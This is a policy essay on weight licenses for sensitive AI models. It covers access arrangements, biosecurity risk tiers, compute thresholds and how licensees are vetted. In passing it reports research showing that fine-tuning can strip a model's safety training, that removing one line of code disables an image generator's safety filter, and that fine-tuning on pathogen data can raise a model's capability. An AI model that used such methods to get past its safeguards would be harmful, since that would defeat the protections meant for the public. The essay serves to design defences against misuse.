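# Licensing access to the weights of sensitive AI models

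## What a weight license is and which models call for one

A weight license is a contract that lets a named organization hold or run the weights of an AI model under stated conditions. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code to run them, make up a trained model. A developer might offer such a license when it judges a model too risky for open release (publishing the weights for anyone to download) but still wants a vaccine laboratory or a government agency to run the model on its own machines. The developer is then the licensor, and the laboratory or agency is the licensee. Most customers of AI companies instead have hosted access, which means they send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the weights stay on those servers.

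In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, listed ways the government might handle powerful models with downloadable weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* includes "licensing requirements for firms granted access to weights", alongside bans on wide distribution, export controls, and staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually as it learns how people use the model. NTIA was considering government requirements, but a developer can also write a weight license voluntarily.

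### What the holder of the weights can do

During training, a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as determining how a model ranks the different parts of its input. Producing them can cost a fortune, but they fit in a file that isn't especially large. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives 130 million parameters for RoseTTAFold, a popular program that predicts how proteins fold, and a reported 1.8 trillion for the language model GPT-4. At two bytes per number, RoseTTAFold takes up about 260 megabytes, which fits on any phone, and GPT-4 about 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

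Someone with the file, the code and enough processors can run the model offline, where the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. They can also copy the file without leaving a trace on the original. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that governments have had far less success controlling exports of software and data than exports of physical goods, and weights have all the properties that make software hard to control.

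Holders can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a developer trained in. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects experiments on this, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a chat model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Safeguards outside the weights are even easier to remove. Moulange and colleagues report that deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Özcan and colleagues cite work in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

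Toh and Jain conclude that a developer's pre-release test results hold only for the weights it tested. This matters for any licensor because once a licensee fine-tunes its copy, the developer's test report no longer describes that copy.

### From open release to hosted access

According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model itself can watch how customers use it, cap the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut a customer off, improve the safeguards, or retire the model. Several arrangements fall between hosting and open release, and in each the developer keeps some of those powers and gives up others.

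| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Download counts, at most | Nothing in copies already taken | Nothing |
| Click-through download | An account or email address, and a ticked box | Nothing in copies already taken | Permission on paper, and future downloads |
| Approved download | Who has a copy, and for what stated purpose | Nothing, unless the holder installs a new version | Permission on paper, and future downloads |
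| Installation on the licensee's machines | Which machines hold the weights, and any logs the licensee agrees to share | Weights and safeguards, if the licensee installs the update | Permission, backed by a demand for deletion |
| Secure enclave | Which software the hardware has loaded, and any usage record built into it | The sealed package, by sending a new one | The decryption key |
| Hosted access | Requests and answers, unless it has promised not to look | Everything, at any time | Any account, at once |

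Whether the weights are released openly, downloaded after approval, or installed on the licensee's machines, the licensee gets the same readable file. These arrangements differ in how much the developer knows about the holder and what the holder has promised. With an approved download, the developer knows whom to pursue if something goes wrong. Installation adds a known location, and perhaps rules about which networks may reach it, but an administrator of those machines can still copy the file to a portable drive. Özcan and colleagues remark that open-weight models have "no undo button", and the same is true of a licensed copy that leaks. Once leaked, it is an open release, except that the public may not know about it.

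A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a model while keeping its weights encrypted so that the machine's operator can't read them. The processor first sends the developer a cryptographic signature proving which software it has loaded. The developer then sends a key that makes the weights readable only inside the protected part of the chip. The developer can stop the model by declining to renew the key when it expires, but not if the key never expires and the machine is offline. The licensee can still ask the model anything the enclave's software allows, so an enclave protects against copying and tampering much better than against improper requests.

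Hosting also has limits. A developer that closes an account can't take back the answers it has already given. And when a cloud company does the hosting, that company sees the traffic, and the developer sees only what their contract allows.

One developer may use several of these arrangements for a single family of models. For example, EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an application programming interface (API), the usual technical form of hosted access, and publishes a smaller version openly for academic research. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, January 2026) describes this example. It was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological dangers. "Managed access" means any arrangement, by weights or by hosting, that admits only approved users. A weight license is one kind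 of managed access. Much of what companies announce as access for trusted partners is another kind, in which the partners don't receive the weights.

### Testing the definition

In most cases, an arrangement is a weight license if a specific, identified party has the weights on machines it controls and accepted conditions to get them. Nearly every openly released model comes with a copyright license, such as the MIT license, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the material as long as the notice stays attached. Such a license isn't a weight license because it isn't granted to a named organization. A government permit to export or possess a model isn't one either, though a government may require a developer to have weight licenses in place.

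A cloud company that serves a developer's model to customers holds a weight license when the weights sit on its servers, its engineers keep the service running, and a contract with the developer governs both. Its customers don't hold one, regardless of their size or how carefully they are vetted, because they receive only the model's answers. If the developer just rents the servers and operates the model itself, the cloud company is more like a landlord, with physical custody of the disks but no right to run what is on them. The developer still has to trust the company not to look at the weights, and reducing that risk is one purpose of secure enclaves.

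Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is a harder case. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest "o-series" reasoning models on Venado. The laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with two sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI would do the work with Microsoft and had not yet chosen the model, which would be "o1 or another o-series model".

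In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. Keating (2026) described the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, written for the news site Vox, and van der Weij reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

The date of the move to the classified network is less clear. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), dated May 15, describes the move as under way. Keating dates it to August and adds that scientists used the system for a wide range of research before then. On August 28 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 and had moved "earlier this year". The move most likely began in the spring and ended by late August, though the accounts don't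 fully agree. In December OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed that the company's reasoning models were on Venado as a shared resource for the three laboratories.

This is in substance a weight license, since a copy of the weights went to a government computer for the use of three named laboratories. Los Alamos did not give the license's terms in either the January or the August announcement, including whether OpenAI may read the logs, send updates or ask for the weights back. OpenAI presumably can't monitor the model from its own offices while it is on a classified network, whatever the contract allows.

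The Venado case also shows that users may need a weight license because their questions are secret, even if the model isn't too dangerous for the public to use. OpenAI was offering o3 to the general public through its hosted service that same spring, but the laboratories' researchers couldn't send questions from a classified network to a company's servers, so the laboratories needed a license.

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins, fits the definition more loosely. As Carter and Butchello describe it, anyone can use a version through an API, while users who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights on terms that Google DeepMind sets. This is an approved download, and counts as a weight license, because the holder is identified and has accepted conditions. But eligibility depends on whether the use is commercial, so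 a university laboratory with poor security may qualify while a pharmaceutical company with excellent security does not. Carter and Butchello note that security and possible misuse are often factors in such decisions too, so the arrangement may not be purely commercial. Still, it is weak evidence about how a license designed around misuse would work.

Fine-tuning services provide hosted access. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through an API. The customer may change the model a great deal but never holds its weights. Customers may still be able to remove the model's protections, as researchers did with a closed model through such a service in an experiment that Toh and Jain cite. But the provider can detect the attack and withdraw the altered model, which nobody can do once weights have been downloaded.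 If the service let customers export the tuned weights, it would be granting weight licenses.

### What makes a model sensitive

A sensitive model is one with capabilities that could contribute to serious harm if somebody misused it. Taken literally that is a low bar (a chemistry textbook would clear it), so the useful work lies in the grading. The NTI framework offers the most concrete grading for biological AI tools, by which Carter and Butchello mean tools that learn from biological data in order to make predictions or designs in biology. It has four levels, each with an example:

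- Level 1, very low: a model that learns from protein sequences and structures and predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules.
- Level 2, low: a biological "foundation model", trained on large and diverse collections of protein or genome sequences, that works across many domains of life but that nobody has validated by experiment.
- Level 3, medium: a model of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists commonly use to carry genes into cells. The model designs variants that evade existing immunity, and it is unlikely to work for other viruses.
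- Level 4, high: a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, which its developers validated with new experimental data on what different variants do.

Three factors can raise a tool's level. The first is the use of new experimental data rather than publicly downloadable data, because a shortage of data on pathogens limits this field. Concern grows if the developers produce such data at large scale or in repeated rounds, feeding each round back into the model. The second is the ability to produce working designs that differ widely from anything in nature, especially if experiments have confirmed that they work. The third is generality, meaning useful output across many organisms or their parts.

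The level 3 model is far narrower than the level 2 model, even though generality is supposed to raise the level. It presumably ranks higher because it directly performs a function an attacker would want, evading immunity, while the broader model has only unproven potential. So capability for misuse comes first in this scheme, and the three factors adjust the result.

Carter and Butchello built the levels from interviews on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people, and a workshop in September 2025. That is a reasonable way to collect expert judgment, but it doesn't test whether the levels track real danger. Two competent groups could easily put the same model a level apart, because the field has no established practice for assigning levels, as Carter and Butchello acknowledge. For help, they point to a rubric from two research organizations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and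 RAND Europe, and adapt from it a list of misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool. A proper assessment would also include an estimate of how likely an attacker is to succeed, but that takes knowledge of how weapons programs work and where they get stuck, and most academic developers have nobody to ask about that.

A model's level then determines who may have access to it and in what form. Carter and Butchello would allow open release of the full model only at level 1. From level 2 upward, only users who pass checks would receive the weights, and the checks would tighten with each level. The checks for API access would be looser throughout. A user who wants a level 3 tool through an API would face the checks that apply to the weights of a level 2 tool, and anyone could use a level 2 tool through an API. Carter and Butchello also want licenses at levels 3 and 4 to forbid users from passing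 the model on.

A weight license therefore makes sense when a model is sensitive and the user has a need that hosting can't meet. Sensitivity alone is a reason to keep the weights off the public internet, and hosting already does that while leaving the developer more control. Hosting also reaches more people, since users need neither powerful computers nor much technical skill. But some users need the weights to work on secret or confidential data, as at Los Alamos. Carter and Butchello also cite peer reviewers, who may have to reproduce a result exactly, and other researchers, who may want to rebuild part of a model in ways that no API permits. On this view, level 3 and 4 tools are the natural candidates for a weight license, and a registered download will often be enough for level 2.

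### General models with cyber skills

NTI's levels cover biological tools and don't work well for general-purpose models that are good at breaking into computers. These models are all highly general, so the generality factor would raise the level of every one without distinguishing between them. Scarce laboratory data are hardly relevant to them. Developers have to test such a model to find out what it can do, so Toh and Jain want tests for dangerous capabilities to be the main factor in deciding which models go into their most restricted tier.

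The route from output to harm is also shorter for an attack program, which runs as written, than for a biological design, which somebody has to turn into a physical organism. That takes a laboratory, materials and skill, and each of those gives other people a chance to intervene. Toh and Jain add a five-step scale of autonomy, from systems that only answer prompts to ones that can acquire resources, start copies of themselves or modify their own deployment. They would restrict models on the top two steps even when the models' measured capability alone wouldn't justify it. This is complicated for a licensor because autonomy depends partly on the software around the model. Whoever holds the weights can write that software, and can turn a question-answering system into an agent with a command line within a week.

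Restricting a general model also prevents more legitimate use than restricting a specialized one. A tool for designing variants of one virus has few users, and withholding it from everyone else deprives them of little. A general model that can find security flaws also writes reports and tutors students, and no one can remove the dangerous skill from the weights and license it separately. Even the security skill has legitimate uses, because defenders search for flaws to repair in the same way that attackers search for flaws to exploit.

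That may be why the most prominent restriction of 2026 limited who could use the model rather than what it could do. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with each customer approved individually. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that about 20 approved partners would have access at first, with broad access to follow. Such a customer list is a form of managed access. The developer can easily widen or narrow the list while it keeps the weights, but narrowing it is much harder once 20 organizations hold copies.

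### Why computing power is a poor guide

Regulators would like a simpler test than any of these, and the usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and for large language models it has tracked capability fairly well. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

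Even the lower threshold, for biological models, was far too high to cover the tools in question. RoseTTAFold, for example, took four weeks to train on eight V100 graphics processors, a type of chip that was already several years old. Moulange and colleagues estimate that this training used at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations and cost about $10,000. They describe this as three orders of magnitude below the biological threshold. The ratio is about 270, closer to two and a half orders, but the model is still far below the threshold. The general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about 270,000 times the RoseTTAFold figure.

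Their paper uses RoseTTAFold to illustrate scale and doesn't single it out as dangerous. A compute threshold low enough to catch a hazardous $10,000 model would also catch many harmless ones from academic groups and start-ups around the world. NTI's level 4 and level 1 examples differ in their training data and function, and an operation count measures neither. Size has the same weakness outside biology. NTIA observed that people generate child sexual abuse imagery with models well below the 10 billion parameters in the US definition of a powerful "dual-use" model. Toh and Jain keep compute as a rough first indicator for general models, one that can move a model into a stricter tier but never exempt it from one. That seems about right, though it won't help with models like RoseTTAFold.

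Carter and Butchello observe that anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing can build an equivalent model without ever seeing the weights. The cost of computing is a serious obstacle for a frontier language model (Moulange and colleagues cite $63 million for GPT-4) but hardly one for a small biological model. If a developer licenses the weights of such a small model but publishes the code and dataset with the journal article, the license restricts very little. The license has to cover the data as well, which is feasible mainly when the data are new and the developer's own. Having such data is also the first of NTI's reasons for raising a tool's level.

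## Deciding which organizations qualify for the weights

A government sometimes decides who gets access to a model, as the US government did for the first customers of GPT-5.6. A developer deciding on its own needs a qualification process, meaning the checks an applicant must pass before it receives the weights. Approving the wrong applicant is more serious than it is with hosted access, because the developer can't take back the weights the way it can close an account.

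The developer needs to know who the applicant is, whether it has a legitimate purpose, whether it can keep the weights secure, and whether it is accountable for what its staff do. An applicant can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another. A respected virologist may have an excellent reason to use a model but keep it on a server that every student in the department can log in to. A cloud company may run highly secure data centers for an owner who wants the weights for a foreign army. Most of the published schemes cover one or two of these criteria well and the rest only briefly.

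### Identity and purpose

NTI's framework sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and deals mainly with applicants' identity and purpose. Carter and Butchello set out who may receive the full model (the code, the training data and the weights), who may use it through an API, and how a developer could check that applicants qualify. The checks accumulate, so an applicant for a level 4 model also goes through those for levels 2 and 3.

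| Risk level | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API | Checks added for the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone | None |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone | Automated check of an email address or phone number; affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users | A phone or video call, or official identification; signs of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications; a training module on misuse, if one exists |
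| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Project plans, supported by grant documents, evidence of institutional oversight, or a colleague who knows the plans |

A short registration form can cover level 2, and many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought it would reduce risk without burdening users much. Level 3 takes more work because a person has to make the call or look through the publications. At level 4, the applicant needs a specific project as well as a general reason for access. A gene therapy researcher has a general reason to use software that designs viral vectors, but to get a level 4 tool, they would also have to show evidence such as a grant for work that depends on it.

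Hosted access needs one level less vetting because the host can keep checking users after admitting them. For example, it can screen requests for high-risk pathogens and ask heavy users for more proof of who they are. A developer that hands over the full model can do none of this, so it has to find out everything it needs to know beforehand. The one-level difference is a judgment, though, because nobody has shown that monitoring can replace exactly one level of vetting, and Carter and Butchello describe many of the monitoring methods as underdeveloped.

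NTI's checks are modeled on those of companies that sell synthetic DNA. These companies look more closely at a customer whose order resembles a pathogen or toxin, and they often want a signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. NTI's list doesn't require this approval, even at level 4. Lighter checks may be enough for hosted access, but they are harder to justify for weights. A DNA order delivers a single sequence, while someone with the weights can produce as many designs as they like and pass the file on. A biosafety officer's signature takes little effort to get, and a developer licensing the weights of a level 4 model would have good reason to ask for one.

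Google DeepMind's process for granting access to the AlphaFold 3 weights is among the lighter ones in use. The first page of the request form has seven fields: a work email address, a Google account address, the applicant's name and country, and the name, country and website of a noncommercial organization. An organization without a website can give a LinkedIn page or an official company listing. Boston University, which offers the software on a shared computing cluster, tells its researchers that the second page has one question, about whether they will give colleagues access to the weights. Google DeepMind aims to reply within two or three business days and grants access at its sole discretion.

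This roughly matches NTI's level 2. Applicants don't describe a project or explain how they will protect the file. That may be reasonable for AlphaFold 3, but it would be a poor template for a model that designs viruses. AlphaFold 3 looks more like NTI's level 1 example (a model that predicts how proteins interact) than anything at the higher levels.

Less guidance is available for general language models. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms of SAGEA, a small developer with ties to Nepal. SAGEA publishes the weights of its smallest model and licenses the two larger ones to some organizations that want to run them on their own machines. It may consider the applicant's intended use, the risks of its sector, the countries where it will deploy the model, its controls against abuse, and whether humans oversee important decisions. These criteria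 are sensible, but the document gives no threshold for any of them, so an applicant can't tell in advance whether it would qualify.

### What data the applicant already has

A related proposal concerns who may have biological data. *Science* published it on February 5, 2026, as *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) recounts in a comparison with NTI's framework. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out the same idea at greater length. They define five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from the data:

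- BDL-0 is nearly all biological data, with no restrictions.
- BDL-1 includes the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Users would need managed access.
- BDL-2 concerns traits such as host range and environmental stability, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would need an accredited identity.
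- BDL-3 concerns transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans. Someone would have to approve the use.
- BDL-4 is data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, in families that could cause human pandemics. Users would go through "pre-screening".

The progression from identity to purpose is much like NTI's. Bloomfield and colleagues name these controls but don't define them in detail, and it isn't clear what pre-screening would involve beyond approving the use.

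An applicant's own data can change what a licensed model is good for. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's coauthors then fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen and at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity. So an applicant that holds BDL-3 or BDL-4 data could turn a licensed level 2 model into something closer to level 4. A licensor should therefore ask what data the applicant has and whether it plans to fine-tune the model on them. NTI's checks don't specifically cover these questions.

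Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of Bloomfield's coauthors, made the same point about fine-tuning in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Some developers leave virology data out of training, but other people can fine-tune a model on the data if they are on the web. She wants legitimate researchers to have such data but does not want them posted anonymously.

The two proposals conflict over the most sensitive models. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the most sensitive data in trusted research environments, where approved users run their code on the data and take away only results that have passed a check. They would also have the operator block the export of raw weights from any model trained there on high-hazard data. NTI's level 4 example, the model trained on high-risk pathogens, appears to use BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, so probably nobody would qualify for its weights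 under the BDL proposal. Carter and Butchello would let a user with a suitable project have the full model, although they also suggest protected hosting that prevents downloads.

### Whether the applicant can keep the weights secure

NTI's table of checks doesn't cover the applicant's computers. This hardly matters for hosted access, but it is a serious gap for weights, because a careless administrator at an honest laboratory can leak the whole model.

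*Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* contains the most detailed security criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued it in January 2025. The department later said it would rescind the wider rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The supplement covers vetting data center operators that want advanced AI chips, but several provisions deal directly with model weights, and a licensor could use it as a checklist.

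BIS wanted operators to have a history of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them. Accredited outside assessors would certify each year that the data centers meet the controls behind FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. The operator would keep advanced models' weights on devices that no other organization uses. The server core would have no windows, and the building would need either a guard patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

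Another provision requires the operator to allow access only through a narrow, well-defined API if someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less. This rule affects large and small models very differently. At about 230 kilobytes per second, it would take six months to extract 3.6 terabytes, the estimate for GPT-4 based on its reported size. The AlphaFold 3 file is about one gigabyte, according to Boston University, and extracting it in six months would take only about 64 bytes per second, or roughly one line of text each second. Practically any useful connection to a small biological model is fast enough to extract the whole model in that time, so rate limits do little to protect it and its licensor has to rely more on the people with access.

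BIS also addressed ownership in much more detail than the biological schemes do. An operator, including its parent and subsidiaries, must have no ties, including joint research, to certain foreign military or intelligence users. It must report investments from Macau, countries under a US arms embargo (including China), and sanctioned parties. The only exception is for some holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever is lower, in companies that trade mainly on exchanges in favored countries. Reviewers would also consider the operator's finances and any record of unauthorized technology transfers.

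An email address and a website can't show any of that. A company can have a real office, real scientists and a sincere research plan, and still have an investor who can demand a copy of whatever it holds. But these criteria reflect US export policy as well as security. A developer in another country might worry about different owners. It also might not want to exclude an engineer who once worked at a Chinese ministry, whom BIS would bar from unescorted access to the data center.

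Few university laboratories could meet the standard for buildings and certification, and it would be excessive for most biological models. Dedicated machines, a named list of people with access and a yearly outside check seem like a reasonable core for a level 3 or 4 model. Ordinary practice is far from this. Under Boston University's instructions, each AlphaFold 3 user on the cluster requests and downloads a personal copy of the weights to comply with Google's terms, then keeps it in a home or project directory. Tying each copy to a named person helps with accountability, but having one copy per user creates more places from which the weights could leak.

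### Who answers for the staff

A licensor can't easily judge every researcher at every organization that applies. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes leaving most of that work to the organizations. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify its customers' identities before serving them. A researcher would apply through their university, company or government laboratory, which would confirm the person's identity and role and vouch for the proposed use. The developer would keep a list of institutions whose assurances it accepts.

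To get onto that list, an institution might show that it has a biosafety committee, federally funded research under established oversight, a good compliance record, or an existing relationship with the developer. Riskier models would have stricter requirements. Everyone would also screen against government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organizations and restricted companies, and exclude anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. An institution could sponsor a visiting scholar or an independent researcher and take responsibility for them. Institutions that repeatedly vouch for people who misuse a tool could lose all access, and developers would share a list of violators so that nobody on it could move to another provider.

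Institutions are better placed than a distant developer to know whether a postdoc works on influenza vaccines, and the threat of losing access gives them a reason to check. But Feldman and colleagues designed the scheme for hosted tools. Its other two layers, screening the model's outputs and watching each user's behavior over time, don't work without a host. Licensing the weights leaves only the institution's vouching, and they warn that this gatekeeping "cannot function as a complete safeguard on its own". The penalty is also weaker, because a university that already has the weights can lose only its access to future ones.

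Feldman and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins in the US, as a precedent. Under the program, laboratories register, appoint a responsible official and control access day to day, while the government runs a security risk assessment on each individual through the Justice Department. A private licensor has no such power, but for the most dangerous models it could require everyone with access to the weights to already hold some form of government clearance.

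Setting the schemes side by side shows how little they overlap.

| Scheme | Identity | Purpose | Security | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Butchello, level 4 | Affiliation, plus a call or official identification | Documents for a specific project | No check | Training module, if one exists |
| Bloomfield and colleagues, BDL-4 | Accredited identity | Approval of the use | Data stay in a controlled environment | Hardware keys and monitoring of behavior |
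| BIS | Owners, parents, subsidiaries and partners | A list of forbidden uses | Yearly outside certification | Background vetting and an insider-threat program |
| Feldman and colleagues | The institution confirms it | The institution vouches for it | Assumes that someone else hosts the model | The institution loses access if it is careless |
| Google DeepMind | Work email and website | Noncommercial use | No question | One question about sharing |

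A developer licensing weights could combine NTI's project check with BIS's security and ownership criteria, and hold the institution responsible for its users. Each added requirement would make the developer more likely to turn away both attackers and honest applicants.

### The arithmetic of screening

None of these proposals includes measured error rates, so any calculation has to use invented numbers. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a model and one of them is malicious. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90 percent of malicious applicants, which would be impressive, and wrongly reject 5 percent of honest ones. On average, they would refuse about 500 honest applicants and stop 0.9 malicious ones, or about 555 honest applicants refused for every malicious one stopped.

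Reviewers refuse many honest applicants for each malicious one they catch because attackers are rare. Better detection barely helps, since even reviewers who caught every malicious applicant would refuse 500 honest people for each one. Cutting false rejections from 5 percent to 1 percent, without improving detection, would lower the number to about 111.

Whether 555 is too many depends on the stakes. If each refusal sets a researcher back by one month, the 500 refusals add up to about 42 years of lost research. That loss is worth accepting if the person stopped would have started a pandemic, but not if that person could have downloaded an equally good model elsewhere or would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

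By these numbers, fewer than 2 in 1,000 rejected applicants are malicious, so a refusal is weak evidence against an applicant. If developers put everyone they refused on a shared blacklist, nearly all the names would belong to honest people. Feldman and colleagues sensibly suggest limiting such lists to objective categories like documented violations and confirmed misrepresentation. But if developers share nothing, a malicious applicant can keep trying. With a 10 percent chance of being approved by each of seven independent developers, they have about an even chance of being approved by at least one.

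Legitimate applicants are sometimes rejected for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose. Boston University warns its faculty and staff that they will be rejected if they enter their university address, rather than a Gmail address, in the Google account field of the AlphaFold 3 form. The university's computing staff can't help them with the form or intervene with Google DeepMind afterward.

### Vetting organizations instead of people

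A weight license usually goes to an organization. Suppose the same 10,000 researchers work at 100 institutions, with 100 at each, so the licensor makes 100 decisions. If it still wrongly rejects 5 percent, it turns away five institutions and their 500 researchers. Grouping researchers by institution therefore doesn't by itself reduce the number wrongly rejected.

Vetting organizations rather than individuals helps because the licensor can make better decisions. With the same budget, it can spend a hundred times as long on each applicant. Organizations also have more records to check than individuals do, including company registrations, accounts, inspection reports and years of published work. If the extra effort reduces wrongful rejections to 1 percent, the licensor excludes one institution and its 100 researchers.

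Requiring applicants to have an organization behind them is a real obstacle for a malicious individual acting alone, but a government can set up a front institution with a website, staff and perhaps some genuine publications. Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme isn't a complete defense against this, and a 90 percent detection rate would be optimistic. BIS's questions about ownership and joint research are more useful for detecting front institutions than a check of email addresses.

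If the one malicious person is instead an insider at an honest institution, the licensor will almost certainly approve that institution, and should. The 90 percent chance of catching this person disappears, leaving only the institution's own vetting. Employers do filter people to some extent when they hire them, but an employee can change after being hired or take a bribe, and bribers have the most reason to target people with access to valuable files.

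The number of people with access matters more than the number of licensees. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is malicious. If 50 organizations each give 200 people access to the weights, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. If each organization limits access to ten people, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The real rate is unknown and could be far lower, but giving fewer people access would still reduce the risk. An applicant that can't say how many of its staff could copy the weights probably isn't ready to hold them.

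Under BIS's measures, operators would vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems and run a program to detect and manage insider threats. NTI's checks cover the individual user's standing as a scientist, which makes impersonation harder but does little to stop a real scientist with bad intentions.

### Whether the criteria favor rich institutions

Applicants with honest purposes don't all have the same chance of passing. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy often favor well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A professor at an old university already has the institutional email address, publication list, grant and biosafety committee that reviewers look for, while a capable scientist at a two-year-old company may have none of them.

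An average error rate can hide a bias against newer institutions. Suppose 9,000 of 9,999 honest applicants come from established institutions, and reviewers reject 2 percent of them but 32 percent of the applicants from newer ones. Reviewers would reject about 500 honest applicants in total, or 5 percent, but an honest applicant from a newer institution would be 16 times as likely to be refused. To check for this problem, a licensor would have to record refusals by type of institution and investigate a sample of them.

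The unfairness could also make the model less useful against disease. An outbreak may begin far from any famous laboratory, and the people closest to it may be the least able to produce the required documents. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their data restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. A licensor could prepare for such an outbreak by qualifying some laboratories in advance.

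One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a human to evaluate applicants' information instead of relying on automated checks. In the example above, a person who spent an hour on each of the 500 or so refusals would need about three months. If this reviewer readmitted 90 percent of the honest applicants and mistakenly readmitted 10 percent of the malicious ones, about 50 honest applicants would remain excluded and the process would stop 0.81 malicious ones. That is about 62 refusals for each malicious applicant stopped, down from 555. Human reviewers have prejudices too, and may trust a famous university without good reason, but a second look at refusals still seems well worthwhile.

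Free or cheap hosted access is probably the best option for most people the checks exclude. It needs less vetting under NTI's framework, and users don't need a secure server room because the weights stay with the host. The security requirement is hard to relax for the sake of fairness. A reviewer can accept a letter from a colleague in place of a publication list, but an unprotected server is easy to break into even if its owner is honest and can't afford better security. Hosted access doesn't help an excluded laboratory that needs the weights themselves, for instance because its patients' data can't leave the building.

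Feldman and colleagues also suggest that start-ups find an established institution to sponsor them or pay an outside company to vet them. This would let some start-ups qualify, but it would also give established institutions a say over newcomers that may compete with them. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, which seems unfair to people who don't know anyone at a university.

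Published criteria would at least let applicants see what they lack, and Carter and Butchello want criteria that are transparent and consistently applied. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a guaranteed deadline and an appeal to a neutral arbiter. They point to the committees at the US National Institutes of Health that decide who may use human genetic data. These committees can take months, scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Google DeepMind is much faster, taking two or three days, but it decides at its "sole discretion", so applicants have no way to contest the answer. Publishing the criteria also lets attackers know what to prepare. That risk is modest when the criteria are hard to fake, like ten years of published research, and larger when applicants need only a website and an email address.

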